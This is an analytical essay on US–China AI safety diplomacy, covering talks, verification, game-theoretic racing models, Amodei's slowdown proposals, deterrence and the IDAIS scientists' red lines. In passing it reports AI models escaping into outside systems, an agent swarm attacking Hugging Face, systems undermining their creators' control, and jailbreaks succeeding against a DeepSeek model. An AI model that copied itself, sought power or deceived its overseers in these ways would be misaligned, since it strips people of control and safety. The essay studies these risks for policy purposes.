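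These two kinds of doubt need different answers. An AI system that escaped and did visible damage might convince someone who thinks such things won't happen, but McGuire would still want to know whether Beijing keeps its promises. A strict Chinese law on testing frontier models might reassure McGuire a little, but it wouldn't sway someone who thinks the danger is imaginary.

### Concessions in return for promises

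In March 2024, two months before the Geneva talks, the newsletter Force Distance Times (2024) called hopes of cooperating with the Chinese Communist Party on AI "a fool's errand". It predicted that Beijing would offer "purported cooperation" on safety in return for easier access to American technology and data.

The Chinese delegates in Geneva did turn quickly to export controls, and Chinese advisers were still complaining about them two years later. Beall reports that everyone he met in China knew the American policies in detail and that their complaints "arrived in the same order", with export controls first. He took this as a sign that Trump's approach to China was working, while McGuire thinks it shows what Beijing wants from any meeting about AI.

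Daniel Remler, one of the American delegates in Geneva, gave the Los Angeles Times a reason the Chinese side might badly want relief when he said that Mythos had impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair". He urged the Trump administration to enter talks with "clear-eyed expectations". *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, by the newspaper's own reporters, goes further and describes a familiar pattern in which Beijing wins easier terms by saying that it is behind. The reporters found the same worry inside Anthropic, which has championed diplomacy. Some people there feared that Beijing could use its weak position to restrain American companies just as they were about to succeed.

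Sceptics correctly predicted that Beijing would ask for looser chip controls, but Beijing has not obtained them by talking about safety. The Biden administration kept its controls after the Geneva talks, and the Trump administration left the controls out of the September talks and moved to tighten them in November. The Trump administration reportedly allowed some sales of H200 chips in the spring, but no safety promise is known to have been part of the deal.

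Most American supporters of talks want to keep bargaining out of them. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose a modest exchange of technical methods, with no concessions sought by either side. They would exclude export controls, open-source policy and Chinese access to American models. McGuire would also accept a dialogue limited to safety. He and the supporters therefore agree on what American officials should refuse to discuss, and disagree mainly about how much talks on safety alone can achieve.

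Remler is less opposed to talks than his warning suggests. He and Jacob Stokes, a colleague at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argued for them in *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026). They ask what should happen if one country's autonomous drone ship collides with the other's, or if an AI system launches a cyberattack on the wrong target. Diplomacy doesn't have to mean giving way, they argue, since a diplomat can also use a meeting to deliver a firm warning. They add that if China walked out or used the talks for speeches, the rest of the world would see that China was responsible.

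### What followed the trade and cyber deals

The Los Angeles Times cites China's entry into the World Trade Organization and its cybersecurity negotiations with the Obama administration as precedents for the pattern. The newspaper says Washington now believes both led to agreements that put American companies at a disadvantage.

When China joined the WTO in December 2001, it promised to cut tariffs, open many of its markets and stop making foreign companies hand over technology in exchange for permission to invest. In return it gained secure access to foreign markets, and its exports grew enormously. American shoppers got cheaper goods, but many American factories closed, and foreign companies kept complaining about subsidies and pressure to share technology. In January 2018 the US Trade Representative told Congress that the United States had "erred" in supporting China's entry on terms that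 failed to produce an open, market-based economy.

China claimed developing-country status when it joined the WTO, but it also accepted obligations that most other members did not have, including a rule that let other members restrict sudden surges of Chinese goods for twelve years. When the United States took specific complaints to the WTO, it won most of the cases that were decided, and China usually changed the measure in question. But China fell well short of becoming the kind of economy Americans had hoped for.

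The cyber agreement was narrower. In September 2015, with the United States threatening sanctions, Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its own companies, but they did not restrict ordinary spying. The security company FireEye reported far fewer break-ins by Chinese groups in June 2016, though the decline had begun in 2014, before the agreement. The decline did not last. In December 2018 the US Justice Department charged two Chinese men with a long hacking campaign, said they had worked with China's Ministry of State Security, and accused China of breaking its promise. Beijing denied the accusations. Stokes and Remler, who want talks on military AI, accept that China's record on the agreement is "poor".

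The cyber case is the more worrying of the two for anyone hoping for promises about AI. Xi made a clear promise in person, and by the American account Chinese intelligence was breaking it within a few years. Unlike stealing a trade secret, however, letting an AI system run out of control brings a government no benefit. It might still gain from skipping the expensive precautions that would have prevented the accident, or from hiding the accident afterwards.

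The WTO case is a good argument against trading chips for safety. The United States gave China something valuable and lasting in return for promises about Chinese domestic policy that outsiders found hard to check. Chips would also be valuable and lasting, because China could keep using them even if it later neglected safety. The incident channel involves no such exchange. If Beijing never used it, the United States would have lost little except the time spent setting it up.

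### Promises nobody can check

McGuire says that any AI agreement with China would be "impossible to verify". Suppose China promised not to train a model above an agreed level of hacking ability. The chips in a Chinese data centre would look much the same to an American inspector whether they were training a model to read X-rays or to break into a power station. A Chinese company could also show the inspector a weaker model and keep the stronger one elsewhere. Examining the real model might require access to its weights, and anyone who has the weights can copy the model. Chinese experts already fear that inspections would be a cover for spying, and American companies would be unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors.

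The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, makes a broader version of this argument. Harding (2026), in *Xi Comes to Washington*, advises American officials to remain sceptical that "non-enforceable or non-verifiable guardrails" will change what China does. He wants Americans to judge summits by whether China has kept its earlier promises, and gives recent reasons for doubt. China had promised in May to buy more American farm products, but its soybean buying had only recently picked up, and its order for Boeing aircraft was reportedly "falling apart". But according to the report he quotes, China was hesitating over the aircraft because it feared depending on American support that Washington could later cut off, which is at least as much a sign of distrust as of bad faith.

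Harding's earlier paper on the Beijing summit, *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), complains of Chinese espionage, stolen intellectual property and smuggled chips. Its main advice about AI is to be very wary of Chinese investment in the American industry. Neither paper discusses loss of control. Harding distrusts China because of how it has behaved in other fields, and he doesn't consider whether a danger to China's own rulers might make it behave differently.

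McGuire focuses more on arms control. He reports that leading Chinese military strategists see arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and that they think concessions to the United States helped weaken the Soviet Union. He also says that China has a poor record of keeping the arms control commitments it does make, but does not list the ones it broke.

McGuire thinks history explains part of this attitude. In his account, American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing of substance until the Cuban missile crisis frightened them, and Chinese leaders have never been through anything similar. The claim about China is too strong, because in 1969 Chinese and Soviet troops fought on their border, Soviet officials hinted at a nuclear attack, and China's leaders left Beijing for fear of one. But that crisis did not lead China into arms control with Moscow, as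 the Cuban crisis had led the Americans, so it may support McGuire's pessimism even though he leaves it out.

The need for verification depends on what each side promises. The exchange that MacCarthy and Schonander propose sets no limits that either side could break. If a Chinese laboratory describes a way of testing whether a model resists shutdown, American engineers can try it and see if it works, without needing to know whether the Chinese laboratory uses it.

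Americans can also check some Chinese models without anyone's permission, because the developers let people download them. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (Knight and Singer, 2026) reports that US government researchers tested a DeepSeek model this way and found that it accepted malicious instructions twelve times as often as leading American models did. Standard tricks for getting round a model's safeguards worked on it 94 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for similar American models. If DeepSeek promised to do better, Americans could check by running the same tests on its next open model.

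They could not do this with a model that a Chinese company kept to itself, and loss of control could begin with such a model. The sceptics are right about this, and Sullivan, who supports talks, agrees that algorithms are much harder to verify than missiles. But McGuire argues that if the United States were far enough ahead, Beijing would keep its promises because superior American models could catch it cheating. He does not explain how the models would do this. If they could, verification would be a hard but solvable technical problem, and the two countries would have a reason to start working on it.

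### Winning as the answer

Trump told the reporters in Ireland that the United States was leading China in AI and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins". He suggested that winning would also help deal with the risks. In May, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, said there was "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI. He said policymakers saw a "winner-takes-all race" and thought the United States had to speed up to win it.

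Sarah Kreps's point that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also to compete applies to companies too. When Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown in September, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and create a "significant national security risk", ABC News reported. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was talking about rivals at home when he said that no amount of "American competitive pressure" could justify recklessness. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, thinks the fiercest pressure on American AI executives comes from one another, though they often say that China leaves them no choice but to hurry.

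In November, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, China, that he would oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate or stifle AI, according to *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026). He rejected global rules only two months after approving a dialogue and an incident channel with China. He can consistently want a channel for warnings and no limits on American companies, but a Chinese official who heard the speech had little reason to think that Washington would slow down if Beijing did.

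McGuire offers a more careful version of the argument for winning. He sees three ways to change Beijing's mind. The United States could loosen its chip controls, let China catch up and hope for the best. It could wait for an AI disaster to frighten Chinese leaders into cooperating. Or it could apply "maximum pressure" by closing every loophole in the controls, including smuggling through other countries and renting chips over the internet. He expects China to produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026, so he believes tighter controls could stretch the American lead from eight months to eighteen or even twenty-four. He thinks Beijing would then fear American AI enough to accept a deal that placed even modest limits on the United States.

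A longer lead over China could make the United States safer. A company two years ahead can stop for six months to fix a dangerous model, while one only eight months ahead would lose most of its lead by doing so. But the company has to be willing to stop, and a lead over China does not protect it from American competitors or prevent an accident at home. The models that got into outside computer systems in the summer of 2026 belonged to American companies, which were already ahead.

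The plan also depends on how Beijing would react. Chinese officials already suspect that AI safety is another name for holding China back, and McGuire openly proposes to hold China back as a step towards a safety agreement. They might negotiate out of fear, as he hopes, or they might conclude that their suspicion was right and spend the next two years working on their own chips. McGuire is confident that pressure would work, but the strongest example he could use is the 2015 cyber deal, in which Xi made a promise under pressure and China did not keep it.

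Christina Knight and Scott Singer argue that a country can try to win and still cooperate. They point out that Boeing and Airbus compete fiercely for the same customers but build aircraft to common safety standards. They think the United States and China could similarly share their methods for finding dangers and keep the results to themselves. For example, experts could compare ways to run a laboratory study that measures whether an AI system helps a beginner make a dangerous substance, using a harmless one as a stand-in.

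The aircraft comparison is useful but a little too comforting. American and European regulators are allies who can inspect factories and investigate crashes, and making an aircraft safer does not also make it a better weapon. Knight and Singer would keep out of the talks any method that requires access to a model's inner workings, because it could reveal how to build a better model. That is sensible for protecting American secrets, but researchers may need such methods to find out whether a model is deceiving them. The common baseline would therefore cover misuse better than loss of control.

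### China as the source of the danger

Many Americans see China as the source of AI's danger. McGuire writes that Chinese cyberattacks and military operations that use AI may soon be the largest threat to the national security of the United States and its allies. Someone who believes this will find it strange to ask Beijing for help with AI safety.

China Books Review's *Before parity* bases its doubts on China's use of cyberweapons, including widespread spying and the planting of malicious software in foreign networks for later use. It says this history "sets a high barrier for trust on AI safety". Anthropic had reported in November 2025 that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations. The essay argues against the United States rushing to exploit its lead in AI, but also against cooperating too early.

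The other main complaint is that Chinese developers copy American models through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one so that it gives similar answers at a fraction of the cost. In an April 2026 memo, the White House science office accused Chinese actors of doing this in "industrial-scale campaigns", though it did not accuse Beijing of approving. On 8 September, sixteen days before Xi's visit to the White House, three US security agencies named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. In talks in July, Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique, as Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train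 home-grown rivals* (2026).

The accusation partly supports the sceptics, because an American laboratory that describes its safety methods to a Chinese company may be helping a company that is already copying its products. But the White House also warned that copying strips away the safeguards that American developers build into their models. If that is true, each American advance may soon appear in a Chinese model that is nearly as capable but much less safe. The United States then has more reason to care about safety in Chinese laboratories, because it cannot count on keeping dangerous abilities out of them.

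In July 2026, the Carnegie Endowment proposed a rough test for deciding which techniques to share. It argued that if a technique made a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to use it. No one can measure safety that precisely, and a suspicious official could dispute both numbers. But the example shows that someone can regard China as an enemy and still want it to have better safeguards.

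Knight and Singer also offer a precedent in which Chinese behaviour improved. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of newborn twins to try to make them resistant to HIV. The Chinese government at first welcomed the breakthrough, but punished him after scientists around the world protested. It later outlawed unauthorised editing of this kind, required central government approval for research on human gene editing and set up a national ethics committee. Knight and Singer say that China's rules are now close to European and American ones, "at least on paper". However, Beijing gave up very little, because it was not relying on this kind of gene editing for economic growth or military strength.

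Former American officials give a more hard-headed reason to talk to a government they distrust. Jeannette Chu handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010. At an Asia Society event in San Francisco in July 2026, she described dialogue as "self-preservation" because it lets Americans see where China is going with AI and where it has succeeded or failed. Chow reports that Chu asked whether Americans really wanted to cut themselves off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

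This is a good answer to sceptics who think that only China benefits from talks, since it does not require Beijing to be sincere. Even a delegation that only complains about chips reveals what it is short of. But Chu's last phrase would confirm what many Chinese officials already suspect about American motives. Thorbecke recommends more of an exchange, in which each side learns what the other fears and what it is doing about it, so that neither has to assume the worst. She does not think this requires the two governments to trust each other. They would still have to be fairly honest, and a Chinese official who reported a dangerous failure would need some assurance that the Americans would not use it against China.

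## Whether a common danger gives rivals a reason to cooperate

Washington and Beijing are each unsure what the other will do, but this would hardly matter if caution were the best choice either way. If AI endangers both countries, each wants the other to be careful. But a government can want its rival to be careful without having a reason to be careful itself, because caution takes time that the rival may use to get ahead.

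Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two standard models of this problem. The two players share an interest in both models, but trust is enough to make them act on it in only one.

### The prisoners and the hunters

In the prisoner's dilemma, the police hold two suspects in separate cells. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves ten years. If both confess, each serves five. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does. Both therefore confess and serve five years, although each would have served only one if both had stayed silent.

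The stag hunt comes from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only if both stay at their posts, but either can leave and catch a hare alone. Half a stag is better than a hare, so a hunter who trusts the other to stay will also stay, but one who expects the other to leave should go after a hare.

Talking helps the hunters much more than the prisoners. Each hunter only needs to be convinced that the other will stay. Each prisoner would gain by confessing even after they had promised each other silence, so they need some way to detect and punish a confession. Dialogue and a better understanding of the danger might be enough if the United States and China are like the hunters, but if they are like the prisoners, they need inspections and penalties, which are much harder to agree on.

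### An example with invented numbers

Suppose each country either develops AI carefully or races. The numbers that follow are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

The prize, meaning all the economic and military benefits of AI, is worth 100. The two states split it equally if both race or both are careful. If only one races, it gets 90 and the careful state gets 10. A catastrophe destroys the prize, and each state also loses an amount D. The chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent if both are careful, 25 per cent if one races and 40 per cent if both race.

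If both are careful, for example, each has a 95 per cent chance of getting 50, which is worth 47.5 on average, and a 5 per cent chance of losing D.

| This state | Its rival | Average result for this state |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 47.5 − 0.05D |
| Races | Careful | 67.5 − 0.25D |
| Careful | Races | 7.5 − 0.25D |
| Races | Races | 30 − 0.40D |

Against a careful rival, racing gains 20 and costs an extra 0.2D, so it pays if D is below 100. Against a rival that races, joining in gains 22.5 and costs an extra 0.15D, so it pays if D is below 150. This leaves three cases:

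- **D below 100.** Racing always pays, as confessing does for the prisoners. If D is 50, each state gets 45 when both are careful and only 10 when both race, but a state that races alone gets 55.
- **D between 100 and 150.** The best choice is to do whatever the rival does, as in the stag hunt. If D is 120, a state with a careful rival gets 41.5 by being careful and 37.5 by racing. If the rival races, it loses 22.5 by being careful and only 18 by racing.
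- **D above 150.** Being careful always pays. If D is 200, a state whose rival races loses 42.5 by being careful and 50 by racing.

Even in the first case, the danger is serious and falls on both states equally, whichever caused it. Two sensible governments may therefore race even if every premise of the shared-threat argument is true. The common danger guarantees caution only if it is large enough relative to what a state could win by racing. People who think AI could kill everyone would put D far above 150, which helps to explain why they find the race hard to understand.

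### What each state believes about the other

Governments act on what they think D is. Suppose it is 120 for both states, but one believes it is 120 and the other believes it is 50. The second state will race whatever the first does. If the first realises this, it will race too, since it would rather lose 18 than 22.5. They end up with a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe, although one of them judged the danger correctly. If both had believed the true figure and trusted each other, they could have had 41.5 each and a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe.

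The same thing can happen if both states believe D is 120 but each thinks the other believes it is 50. A state that puts D at 120 should be careful only if it thinks there is at least a 53 per cent chance that its rival will be careful too. That threshold is 75 per cent if the state puts D at 110 and 16 per cent if it puts D at 140, so a more fearful state can be careful with less trust in its rival.

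Promises don't provide much of this confidence. When D is 120, a state that means to race still wants its rival to be careful, because it would then get 37.5 instead of losing 18, so it would make the same promise as a sincere state. Xi's calls for human control and Bessent's talk of shared risks could come from either kind of state. A government is more convincing when it does something that would set back a state that meant to race, such as imposing strict limits on its own companies.

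On 8 September 2026, Bessent said that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". The Center for American Progress said this could mean either that Chinese cooperation would change the American position or that it would make no difference. On the first reading, the United States would pause if China did, but an official who would race anyway also has a reason to blame China. Trump's remark that AI's dangers "won't happen" is more worrying, since someone who puts the chance of catastrophe near zero will race however much harm a catastrophe would do. The evidence on Chinese beliefs is also mixed. Talk of losing control has increased in China in recent years, but there are few binding rules.

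In the subtitle of *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, the blogger Noah Smith (2026) writes that "we need to make CHINA properly scared". If Beijing's belief moved from 50 to 120, both states could choose to be careful, but only if Washington was frightened too. If Beijing moved to 200 while Washington stayed at 50, Beijing would slow down alone and Washington would race past it. Chinese officials can see this, so they have a reason to distrust frightening news from Americans.

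### What the example leaves out

The two states in the example are equal, but the United States is ahead of China. A leader can be somewhat cautious without losing first place, but the country behind may see that caution as its best chance to catch up.

Each state in the example also makes a single decision, whereas several competing companies develop American AI. A company can lose only what it has, while a catastrophe can do far more damage than that to a country, so a company may behave as if D were 50 even when its government believes D is 120. Its closest rival may also be another American company. The government would then have to restrain its own companies before it could offer China anything.

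Cooperation is more likely if the two states face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose they face it every year and D is 50. A state that breaks an understanding gets 55 instead of 45 in the first year, a gain of 10. If its rival then races every year in return, both get 10 instead of 45, so the state that broke the understanding loses 35 a year. Even a fairly short-sighted government would keep the understanding. But the threat of retaliation works only if later years matter. If "whoever wins AI wins", as Trump says, one successful dash could settle the contest, and later retaliation would make no difference. An irreversible loss of control would also end the repeated game.

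Cooperation requires each side to see what the other has done. A laboratory can race in secret, and a burst of progress that looks like racing may come from a clever idea. If a government retaliates against racing that never happened, it can start the race it feared. Better monitoring would make cheating riskier if the rivals face a prisoner's dilemma, and would give them a reason to trust each other if they face a stag hunt.

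### Racing when everyone knows the danger

In the example, beliefs carry much of the blame. But an older mathematical model suggests that rivals can race into disaster even when all of them understand the danger. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI.

Each team has a capability drawn at random between zero and a maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The probability that this AI avoids disaster equals the winner's safety level, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

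Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A rival's success is worth 1 minus the "enmity" between the teams, so a team doesn't mind who wins when enmity is 0 and thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster when it is 1.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that cuts its safety slightly becomes a little more likely to win, which matters more to it when enmity is high. But the cut also makes its AI more dangerous, which matters only if it wins. The two effects balance when safety equals the maximum capability divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams. With a maximum capability of 1, full enmity and two teams, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent.

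Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With the maximum capability still at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody's capability known | Each knows its own | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
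| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The percentages depend heavily on the assumptions, but the pattern is informative. Less enmity makes every case safer, while more teams make these cases more dangerous. The effect of more teams is worrying for a race between two countries that each have several leading companies. Surprisingly, the teams are safest when they know least about their own and their rivals' strength. A team that learns it is weak takes more risks to compensate, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front.

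The information in these formulas is about capability, so they may not be a reason to avoid every kind of openness between Washington and Beijing. The teams never learn how careful their rivals are, and cannot make an agreement that depends on it. If a Chinese laboratory tells Americans how it stops models from copying themselves, the Americans learn something about its precautions without learning how close it is to overtaking them. Telling them that the gap has shrunk to a few months could be more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues accept that secrecy can make trust harder, and suggest that rivals reduce enmity by sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims or merging their projects.

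When everyone's capability is known, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Below that maximum, a smaller lead or greater enmity makes the leader less careful. At full enmity, for example, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of only 0.3.

### Dario Amodei's limited slowdown

Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, said much the same about real companies on 12 September 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier* argued that the industry must slow the rate at which it improves its models, for two reasons. First, AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, so it could advance faster than people's ability to control it. Second, the swarm of OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face showed what a misaligned system might do if it were more capable. Amodei feared that in six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the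 entire internet.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, independent evaluators would work inside each leading company with roughly the access of an employee, which Anthropic committed to at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side could verify the other's compliance.

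China limits how far the second step can go. Amodei wrote that pacing in democracies "will be limited by the lead that US companies have" over authoritarian regimes, above all the Chinese Communist Party, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* (2026). To keep China from narrowing the gap, he also wanted tighter controls on advanced chips and stronger measures against copying American models through distillation and stealing model weights.

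*AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 观察者网, describes Amodei as torn in his essay between fear that AI will run out of control and fear that China will pull ahead. Its headline is a complaint that Americans bring China into every argument about slowing AI down. The article reports Amodei's worry that the United States might restrain itself because it trusted China to do the same, and that China might then carry on. He therefore insisted on strict verification. In a CBS interview the next day, he supported a long-run speed limit on AI development for everyone but was unsure it was possible, because being ahead brought such a large military advantage.

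Amodei reasons like a player in a stag hunt, who prefers to cooperate but guards against the other player's defection. He believes in the danger and would accept a common limit, but he opposes slowing American companies so much that China overtakes them. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but in the spring of 2026 several estimates put the American lead at only seven or eight months. On those figures, American companies would use up their lead before gaining the time he wants, unless China also slowed down or the lead grew.

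Chip controls might lengthen the lead, but they also increase Chinese hostility. In the formula for the leader's safety, doubling the lead adds no safety if enmity doubles too. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry took the essay as evidence that Washington wants "technological hegemony". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei accepted the need for China's cooperation while proposing to hold China back. Amodei can reply that Americans can't safely slow down without the controls. Both points are fair, so this kind of restraint does little to reassure a rival.

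David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, also objected. According to 观察者网, he said that OpenAI and Anthropic could slow down by themselves if they really thought their models were dangerous, and he called giving up some performance for reliability good business. If he is right, companies have a business reason to take some care whatever China does. Amodei seems to agree about small steps. In November Anthropic promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using a significantly more capable new model to help build its successors.

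*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build it first. The essay supported coordination with China on safety as long as the United States kept its export controls. It also proposed laws requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next one.

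The next day, the forecaster Eli Lifland replied in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that this was far too little. Lifland estimated that the longer waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China.

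Lifland would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing the race. A pause is a much better signal than a speech because a government that intended to race would not want to lose the time. But it could persuade Beijing only that Washington believed in the danger. Chinese leaders who did not believe in it themselves would continue their own research during the pause and gain time on the United States.

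### Deterrence instead of trust

A government that cannot convince its rival that AI is dangerous might still deter it by threatening retaliation. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the company Scale AI, relies on this kind of deterrence. It argues that a state that rushes for superintelligence will either lose control of it or gain the power to dominate everyone else. Its rivals could not accept either outcome, so they would sabotage the project first, with cyberattacks or, if those failed, physical attacks on its data centres. The paper calls this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

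The threat of sabotage could work even on a state that doesn't fear an accident, as long as it believes its rival will act. In the invented example, when D is 50, a state gains 10 by racing against a careful rival, so it should be careful if it expects to lose more than 10 to sabotage. Because the state doesn't have to believe that AI is dangerous, this approach has an advantage over the shared-threat argument, especially for Americans who think Beijing will never treat loss of control as a common danger.

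But this stops only a state that would have raced alone. If both are already racing and D is 50, each gains 15 by continuing, so the threat has to be larger and apply to both. The rivals must also be able to detect a race early enough to stop it. A large data centre is hard to hide, but researchers can make much progress by improving algorithms, which changes nothing visible from outside. Sabotage could also start the conflict that both sides wanted to avoid, particularly if the victim could not tell why its systems had failed. Deterrence is aimed at deliberate bids for dominance, but a laboratory might lose control of a model through carelessness.

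### Safety research that rivals can share

A more modest approach is to make AI safer for both sides without changing who is ahead. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, by Ben Bucknall of Oxford University and 21 co-authors, examines which research would allow this. It considers four ways cooperation could backfire: by advancing dangerous abilities everywhere, helping the rival more than oneself, revealing secrets about other sensitive technology, or giving the rival an opening for sabotage.

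Bucknall and colleagues judged research on verification to be one of the easier areas for cooperation. A verification method checks something that a developer has already claimed, such as how much computing power it used to train a model, so it need not reveal anything new about how to build one. The Open Skies Treaty similarly let countries fly over each other's territory, but only with approved sensors whose resolution they had agreed in advance. Inspectors in a data centre might still learn about its security, and a rival that helped to design the method could hide a way to cheat in it. They suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find such flaws.

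The other easier area for cooperation is shared protocols, written procedures and standards that mostly record what both sides already know. Rivals could agree on what counts as an AI incident and what each side should report, which the new US–China channel badly needs. They could also set standards for protecting model weights without showing each other the weights. The main risk is political, because governments and companies often try to write standards that favour themselves.

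Sharing infrastructure is harder, because computers that two countries provide for safety research can also be used to train dangerous models, and either side might tamper with the hardware. Testing models together is difficult because testers try to draw out the best a model can do, and the methods they use can make it more capable. Telling models to "think step by step", for example, made them much better at many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products. Tests for false or biased answers carry less of this risk, but they are less relevant to loss of control.

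The paper compares the risks of each kind of research and leaves the benefits for later work. Better safety methods can reduce the danger, but they can also tempt a government to take more risks. Suppose that shared research halved every chance of catastrophe in the invented example, to 2.5, 12.5 and 20 per cent. Racing would then be the better choice for any state that put D below 300, whatever its rival did. If two states that put D at 120 had both been careful, they would start to race, and their chance of catastrophe would rise from 5 to 20 per cent. If they had already been racing, it would fall from 40 to 20 per cent. The United States and China look more like the second pair, so they would probably gain from the research.

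Verification does not have this drawback, because it makes racing easier to detect but no safer. It could also help a suspicious rival accept a promise. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a halt led by the United States and China that relies on verification because the two don't trust each other. According to the paper, the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but new ways of developing AI could weaken it, and the political will does not yet exist.

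## What the scientists' and experts' dialogues have achieved

Scientists and former officials from the United States and China met to discuss AI years before their governments did. They have agreed on much more than the governments have, including on loss of control. It is harder to say whether either government has acted differently because of these meetings.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

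The most ambitious of these meetings, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), began in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. Four computer scientists convened it: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu who had moved to Tsinghua. At each meeting, scientists and governance specialists talk in private for a few days and then publish a joint statement in English and Chinese. Roughly 20 to 30 people signed each of the first four statements, according to the lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*.

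The Ditchley signatories wanted governments to register powerful models, monitor large data centres and require independent audits of developers. They asked the leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They also proposed "clear red lines". Operators would have to shut down any system that crossed one immediately, "including all copies", and governments would cooperate to keep such shutdowns possible. The full text is in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), from CHAI, Russell's research group at Berkeley.

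The scientists did not say at Ditchley what the red lines were. They named five in Beijing in March 2024, in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). No AI system should:

- be capable of copying or improving itself unless people expressly approve and help;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction;
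- be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or similar harm;
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

The September 2024 meeting in Venice dealt mostly with the institutions that would enforce such lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) called for national authorities to agree on how they would report incidents and respond to emergencies. Before releasing a model above a set level of ability, a developer would have to present a "safety case", a quantitative argument strong enough to convince other scientists that the model was safe. The signatories thought tests alone gave too rough a picture. They also called for global funds for verification research and asked states to keep safety work separate from their competition over capabilities, although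 dual use makes this separation difficult.

Geoffrey Hinton joined Yao, Russell and others in Shanghai in July 2025, where the main subject was AI systems that deceive people. The scientists asked for red lines on actions that AI must never take, whereas three of the five Beijing lines had forbidden abilities. A model that can manage a company's servers can probably also copy its own files to another machine, so under the Beijing lines a strict regulator would have had to ban many useful agents. A rule about actions is easier for developers to accept, but nobody knows that a system has broken it until the system has acted.

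The scientists' description of the danger also changed from one meeting to the next.

| Meeting | Timing of the danger | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley, October 2023 | "in the coming decades" | Future systems "may escape human control altogether" |
| Beijing, March 2024 | "within our lifetimes" | A source of catastrophic risk, together with misuse |
| Venice, September 2024 | "could arrive at any time" | Potentially catastrophic for all of humanity; the science needed to prevent it does not yet exist |
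| Shanghai, July 2025 | Warning signs already present | Some systems show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts" |
| London, April 2026 | Serious cyberattacks within a year | One of the "broader set of risks ahead" |

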